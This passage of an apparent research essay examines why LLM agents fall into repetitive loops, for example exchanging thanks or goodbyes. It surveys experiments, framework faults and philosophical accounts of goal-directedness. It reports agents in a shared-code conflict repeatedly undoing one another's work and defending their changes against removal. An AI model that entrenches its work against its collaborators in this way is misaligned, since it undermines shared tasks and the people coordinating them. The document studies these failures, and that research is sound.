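Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, started from the Claude result and looked for similar states in DeepSeek V3. Bricknell gave the model the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection, rather than having it talk to another model, and at the end of each asked it to "deeply feel into" the part of itself that was most alive. The embeddings of the answers formed five clusters. A simple statistical model could partly predict the cluster from the conversation, with a kappa of 0.505.

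This shows that the model's answer depends on what it has just read. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster consisted of sensual answers. It provides little evidence about attractors, because each conversation led to a single answer, which was not fed back. A reader objected that the unusual question may have produced the clusters, and suggested asking the model in plainer words to describe its current state. If the clusters then disappeared, the question would have been their cause.

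The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), from a project in the MATS research training programme, provides a more direct comparison. Two copies of the same model talked for 30 turns, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and one of five open invitations, such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." This was repeated with various models, and each had recognisable habits, roughly consistent across the five openings. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed systems and kept revising them, while copies of Grok drifted into excited, barely coherent slang.

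Two copies of GPT-5.2, asked to talk about climbing, began by asking about each other's level and offering tailored advice. They moved on to why different gyms grade the same climb differently, and then polished a sentence to say to a stranger who complains about it. Later they repeated one remark word for word until one agent shortened it, without outside help. They immediately got stuck on the shorter version, "Grades are local" followed by a second short sentence, and were still repeating it when the published excerpt ended.

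Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often. In one conversation, two copies agreed that they had reached a natural end, said goodbye and exchanged several empty messages. Then one called the silence "just the recursive loop in its final form". The other agreed that even the silence had become a joke, and they said goodbye again. The exchange seems to have continued more because the copies had no way to leave than because they were strongly drawn to silence. A commenter suspected that the author had used a different instruction for these runs, because the copies seemed to know from the start that both were AI systems.

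The author also tested OLMo, an open model with published versions from many points in its training. In the first stage of chat training, the model learns to imitate example answers. At step 6,000 of this stage, every conversation became stuck in exact repetition, typically of a message such as "You're very welcome!" followed by an offer of help. Conversations were more varied after the next stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The author suspects that long conversations push a model back towards its behaviour before chat training. But the repeated messages were an assistant's stock phrases, so at least their wording must have come from chat training.

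In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader estimated how repetitive the conversations were by compressing the files, a method the reader called crude. Repeated text takes up less space when compressed. Files from Trinity Large shrank by a factor of 57, those from Llama 3.3 70B by 34, and those from GPT-5.2 by 11 or 12. Files from mixed pairs, such as GPT-5.2 with Grok, shrank by a factor of only 3 to 4. This would suggest that a different partner prevents much of the repetition, but the files may have contained different numbers of conversations, and longer files can compress more.

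Pairs of different models can also get stuck in loops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called synchroil and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then warned that they were stuck in a pattern and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, but the two went on to send each other wave symbols and the sentence "Synchroil rests." As in CAMEL, the loop continued after an agent had correctly identified it.

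A final experiment used a list of prohibitions, including one on designing frameworks or protocols, to try to keep GPT-5.2 out of its usual state. Given an open-ended invitation to talk, the copies of the model began normally, discussing why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 they were sorting a hypothetical person's problems using code words. Given the same prohibitions and an instruction to talk about climbing, they stayed on the topic in all three runs and produced no endless loop. They still analysed a slipping foot step by step, as GPT-5.2 otherwise analyses a protocol.

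## Does the loop belong to the system or to its parts?

If two copies of GPT-5.2 keep sending each other the same remark about climbing, the model may have a fault, each copy may be prompting the other to repeat itself, or the program may never stop calling them. A developer who blames the model will replace it, one who blames the exchange will change who talks to whom, and one who blames the program will limit the number of calls.

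### Loops without a partner

The simplest reason to attribute loops to the agent is that it also loops alone. Models repeat pasted sentences, failed calls and finished steps when nobody is writing to them, so a partner seems unnecessary to explain the loops. Repairs to a single agent also reduce looping. In Gumaan's simulated office, 29% of the small models' runs ended in a loop under the standard set-up, compared with 4% when the program replaced the failed call with a description of the fault and barred the model from writing that call again.

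*Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents in everyday use recovered from misbehaviour 90.93% of the time in conversations with a single intervention. When an agent misbehaves, for example by reading the same file again and again, the system advises it on how to correct course, and a judge model then reads the next 15 steps. The recovery rate covers every kind of misbehaviour, not only loops. It leaves out conversations with more than one intervention, which probably include many where the first piece of advice failed.

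A repair that works doesn't show where the cause was. If a hotel clerk and a guest keep offering each other further help, a developer can stop the loop by teaching either of them to leave, and would then blame whichever one they happened to repair. Success may also depend on which agent can end the conversation. In MARG, only the leader could end the discussion, so changing the leader would have stopped the repeated thanks even if the workers' eager replies had kept them going.

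A fairer test would repair each agent while leaving the other unchanged, then repeat with new partners. If only repairing the clerk ends the loop, whoever the guest is, the clerk probably has a fault. If repairing either agent works, the result gives no reason to blame one more than the other.

A repair can also remove the loop without fixing the underlying weakness. Gumaan found that blocking the failed call stopped the repetition but didn't solve the task. The agent had more steps left, and whether it could use them well depended on the model.

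### Loops without a faulty agent

The best evidence that the combination of agents causes the loop comes from cases in which every agent follows its instructions, as in the online shop and the conflict over the translated code. A developer who inspected these agents one at a time would find nothing to repair. In debates, too, a model's final messages depended on its partner.

One reply is that combining the models only triggers tendencies that each already has. Salt dissolves only when someone puts it in water, yet chemists treat solubility as a property of salt. Likewise, a model that answers thanks with thanks has that tendency before it interacts with a partner.

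Some results fit this reply. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Haiku pulled each of its five partners towards its own style more than they pulled it, although the difference was small with Qwen 3.5. That looks more like a trait of Claude Haiku than a peculiarity of each pair. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since a model whose final style varies widely between debates will seem to move further towards any partner. Anthropic's conflict over the shared code had the same structure for every model, yet some models nearly always reached a truce while others often kept fighting.

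For the reply to explain anything, someone must be able to measure the tendencies in advance. Say that the clerk answers a scripted thank-you with another one 95% of the time, and the guest does so 60% of the time. If earlier messages have no effect, their exchange survives each round with probability $0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$, and ten rounds with probability

$$0.57^{10} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4%. If 30% of real exchanges last that long, the separate tests have missed something, perhaps the effect of all the thanks that have piled up. A defender could answer that the guest also has a tendency to keep thanking this particular clerk after nine rounds. But anyone can describe any behaviour in this way after the event, and the description would no longer predict anything.

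Even if testing each model separately predicts the loop, the tendency may not be a fault. Answering thanks with thanks is polite when talking to a person, who will then end the conversation. A developer might sensibly leave both models as they are and change the setup instead. In the conflict over the code, the obvious thing to change is the set of tasks.

### What a missing limit explains

A run can go on forever only if the program has no rule that stops it. This makes the missing rule an attractive explanation, and adding one ends the run even if nobody knows why the models repeat themselves. Hou and colleagues found a missing limit in all 68 faults they confirmed.

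That figure follows from their definition, though, because they confirmed a fault only if no strong limit covered the repeated path. They also recorded what keeps the cycles going, and some faults had several causes. In 28 cases, the outcome of a tool call controlled whether the program tried again, and in 26, the decision to stop depended on the model.

One of the faults is in a project called LiteRAG, where a planner keeps requesting a plan from a model until it gets one that the program can read and accept. If the model's first plan is valid, the loop ends immediately, but the same code runs indefinitely if the model makes the same formatting mistake every time. The missing limit on attempts makes the endless loop possible, but the malformed plans cause it and make up its content.

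Hou and colleagues also list a missing exit in 23 faults. If the models in those programs had no way to end the loop, the program is much more responsible for it than it is in LiteRAG.

The program also affects what the agents write by selecting what they read. With the same models, deleting the failed attempt raised the share of Gumaan's runs that ended in a loop from 29% to 67%. The argument for blaming the framework for loops would therefore be stronger if it included the framework's rules for keeping and discarding text as well as its rules for stopping.

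*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) provides further evidence for this. Kaplanski had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted other text partway through. Kaplanski sorted the texts into clusters and checked whether an insertion had pushed a run out of its cluster and whether the run was still outside it at the end.

When the model could read only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion had this lasting effect in about 36% of runs. When it could read the whole history, the figure was about 50%, and a 1,500-token insertion raised it to between 75% and 80%. With the shorter memory, the insertion had usually dropped out of the model's view before the run ended. So whether a run returns to its old pattern can depend on how much of the history the program keeps.

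These runs tended towards recognisable kinds of text, a looser pattern than an endless exchange of goodbyes. They also varied by chance, since two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

### Which tests researchers have tried

The five tests described earlier could help to settle these arguments, but researchers have applied few of them to actual loops between agents.

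| Test | Exchanges of thanks and goodbyes | Repeated steps | Repeated handoffs | Conflicts over shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied openings | In part, with open-ended chats and debates | Yes, across many kinds of task | No | No, one scenario repeated many times |
| Disturb the loop | Only in related conversations | In part, with advice or a brief takeover for single agents | No | No |
| Replace one partner | In part, with mixed pairs, but nobody counted the loops | In part, when another model continued a single model's text | No | No, all three agents always ran on the same model |
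| Fixed script | No | In part, with one decision after a fixed history | No | No |
| Working way to stop | In part, with no comparison group | In part, with no comparison group | No | In part, agents could stand down, with no comparison group |

The evidence on handoff loops consists of developers' reports and searches of source code, though these loops would be among the easiest to test. An experimenter could replace Accounts with a script that always returns the customer's request to Billing and count how often Billing sends it back. Repeating the test with a request that clearly belongs to Billing would show whether Billing passes on work in general or only when its instructions are unclear.

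*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports the closest thing to a disturbance test for exchanges of thanks. In three runs of 200 rounds each, the program periodically added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts. The conversations changed direction briefly and then became as uniform as before. But the program never stored the passages in the agents' memory, so the agents soon stopped seeing them. Kaplanski's results suggest that a disturbance that stayed in the record might have had a more lasting effect.

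The most useful missing test in the conflict over the code is to replace one of the three agents. If two copies of Opus 4.6 reached a truce much more often when the third agent ran on Mythos 5, a partner could evidently persuade them to stop fighting. If they fought as often as before, their own tendencies would be the better explanation, since a truce requires all three to agree.

### Goals, marbles and pendulums

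Two agents that return to their goodbyes every time an experimenter interrupts them can seem to be trying to get back to them. In the twentieth century, philosophers and biologists debated a similar question about animals and machines. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different paths. Persistence means that it adjusts when something threatens to push it off course.

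Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with the water in a mammal's blood. Its concentration stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on the current concentration.

A loop that passes the tests with varied openings and disturbances has both of Nagel's marks. A marble in a bowl has them too, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns after a push, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. A frictionless pendulum is the equivalent example for cycles, because it keeps swinging back and forth much as two agents keep exchanging goodbyes. Nagel conceded that if such systems counted as goal-directed, almost every process would have a goal and the term would be useless.

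He therefore added the condition that independent variables must govern the system's behaviour. Bedau answers with more complicated pendulums that still have no goal. If the weight hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, gravity and temperature both affect the swing. If the weight is steel and there is a magnet below it, two independent forces bring it back.

Nagel later required that the system's own structure bring about the balance. For example, a governor controls a steam engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. But a marble in a bowl also meets this requirement, since it returns to the bottom only while the bowl is intact.

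These counterexamples matter for agents because a conversation depends on far more variables than a pendulum does, and that complexity can make a repeated return to one state look like proof of a goal. Tugby (2024) finds a similar difficulty in definitions based on what a system would do in different circumstances, which are hard to protect from counterexamples without making them circular or trivial. A disturbance test also measures what a system would do in different circumstances, so passing it can't settle whether the agents have a goal.

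Bedau thinks a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl serves no goal because it benefits nothing, not because the system is too simple. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble's return would serve a goal because it would benefit the animal, even though the physics would be the same. A vortex in a draining bath needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the vortex, which has no interests. An exchange of goodbyes between agents is like the vortex because each message helps bring about the next, but nobody benefits and the owner pays for it. Benefit can't fully explain goals, however, since a person can have a goal that benefits nobody, such as counting every brick in a wall.

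In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors. They connect these goals to the way an organism maintains its own organisation, so stability alone does not make something a goal. Language-model agents keep running because a program calls them, whether or not they are caught in a loop of thanking each other.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) compares Nagel's views with those of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint. A salmon's journey, for example, ends at the stream where it hatched. Two agents that reach their goodbyes keep talking. By this standard, ending the conversation is a better candidate for their goal than the loop, which happens when they can't end it. If both agents leave as soon as they have a working exit, they were probably not aiming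 at the goodbyes.

### Does a goal predict anything new?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical approach, which he called the intentional stance. It involves treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them, then checking whether this predicts its behaviour. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts such approaches, which look for a certain pattern of behaviour, with those that require real internal representations.

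Attributing a goal to the agents is useful when it predicts something that a simpler rule doesn't. If two agents keep thanking each other, the rule that each message tends to resemble the last already predicts another thank-you, without assuming that the agents want anything. A goal of continuing the exchange would also predict that the agents find a way around an obstacle to it, which the simpler rule doesn't.

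In Gumaan's experiment, once the program had barred a failed call, the models could have got around this by writing the same call in a slightly different form. The rate of repeats was the same whether Gumaan counted only exact copies or included equivalent forms, which shows that they didn't. The models strongly tended to copy the text of the call but showed no sign of having the call itself as a goal. These were small models working alone, so the result doesn't rule out such a goal in larger ones.

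The agents in the conflict over the code did find ways around obstacles. They protected their work with methods that anticipated how the others would try to remove it. It makes sense to explain this by assuming that each agent wanted to install its own language. Adding that the three together wanted the backend to keep changing languages would not help us predict anything more.

Researchers who require real internal representations would instead have to find a state inside each model that stands for continuing the exchange, and show that changing this state makes the agents stop or carry on. Shea argues that explanations of this kind should also require some unity of purpose, which is hard to establish for two agents that may share only a transcript.

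### Can a team of agents have a goal?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations such as companies and governments can be agents in their own right. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. List (2021) discusses group agency alongside artificial intelligence.

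A group's view can differ from what most of its members think. Three agents might have to decide whether a program is ready for release, which requires passing tests and a complete manual.

| | Do the tests pass? | Is the manual complete? | Is the program ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

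If the team votes on the two requirements and acts on the results, it will release a program that two of its three members think isn't ready. Predicting what such a team does requires knowing its procedure as well as its members' opinions.

A team like Magentic-One has some of what List and Pettit require of a group agent, because its lead agent monitors and corrects the others. But these corrections are meant to get the team out of loops. For the loop itself to be the team's goal, the corrections would have to keep the team in it.

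Two agents exchanging thanks have a shared record but no common standard for correcting each other. A shared record isn't enough for a group belief, either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and divided the decisive facts among the agents. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose the better option, but most models' groups chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, even though their members together had the facts they needed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose it about 85% of the time.

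In the conflict over the code, the agents came closest to being a group agent in the Mythos 5 groups that settled the matter with a performance contest, because they then acted on a standard that all three accepted. They had no such standard while they were still replacing one another's work.

An experimenter would have to establish what the agents return to before showing that a loop is itself a goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. According to Wright, light and oxygen vary together, so observation alone can't show which of them the plankton are keeping steady, but an experiment with artificial light can.

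Goodbyes also tend to occur alongside agreement, short messages and a finished task. If a pair of agents kept agreeing but stopped saying goodbye as soon as they had something else to agree about, the goodbyes would not have been the goal.

The experimenter could then give both agents a working exit, block their usual phrases, and penalize continuing, for example by letting them exchange further messages only if they abandon a task they normally complete. If the pair merely has a habit of repeating recent text, it should leave or get stuck on some other phrase. It would be much harder to explain without a goal if the agents repeatedly gave up the task and found new ways to restore the same exchange.
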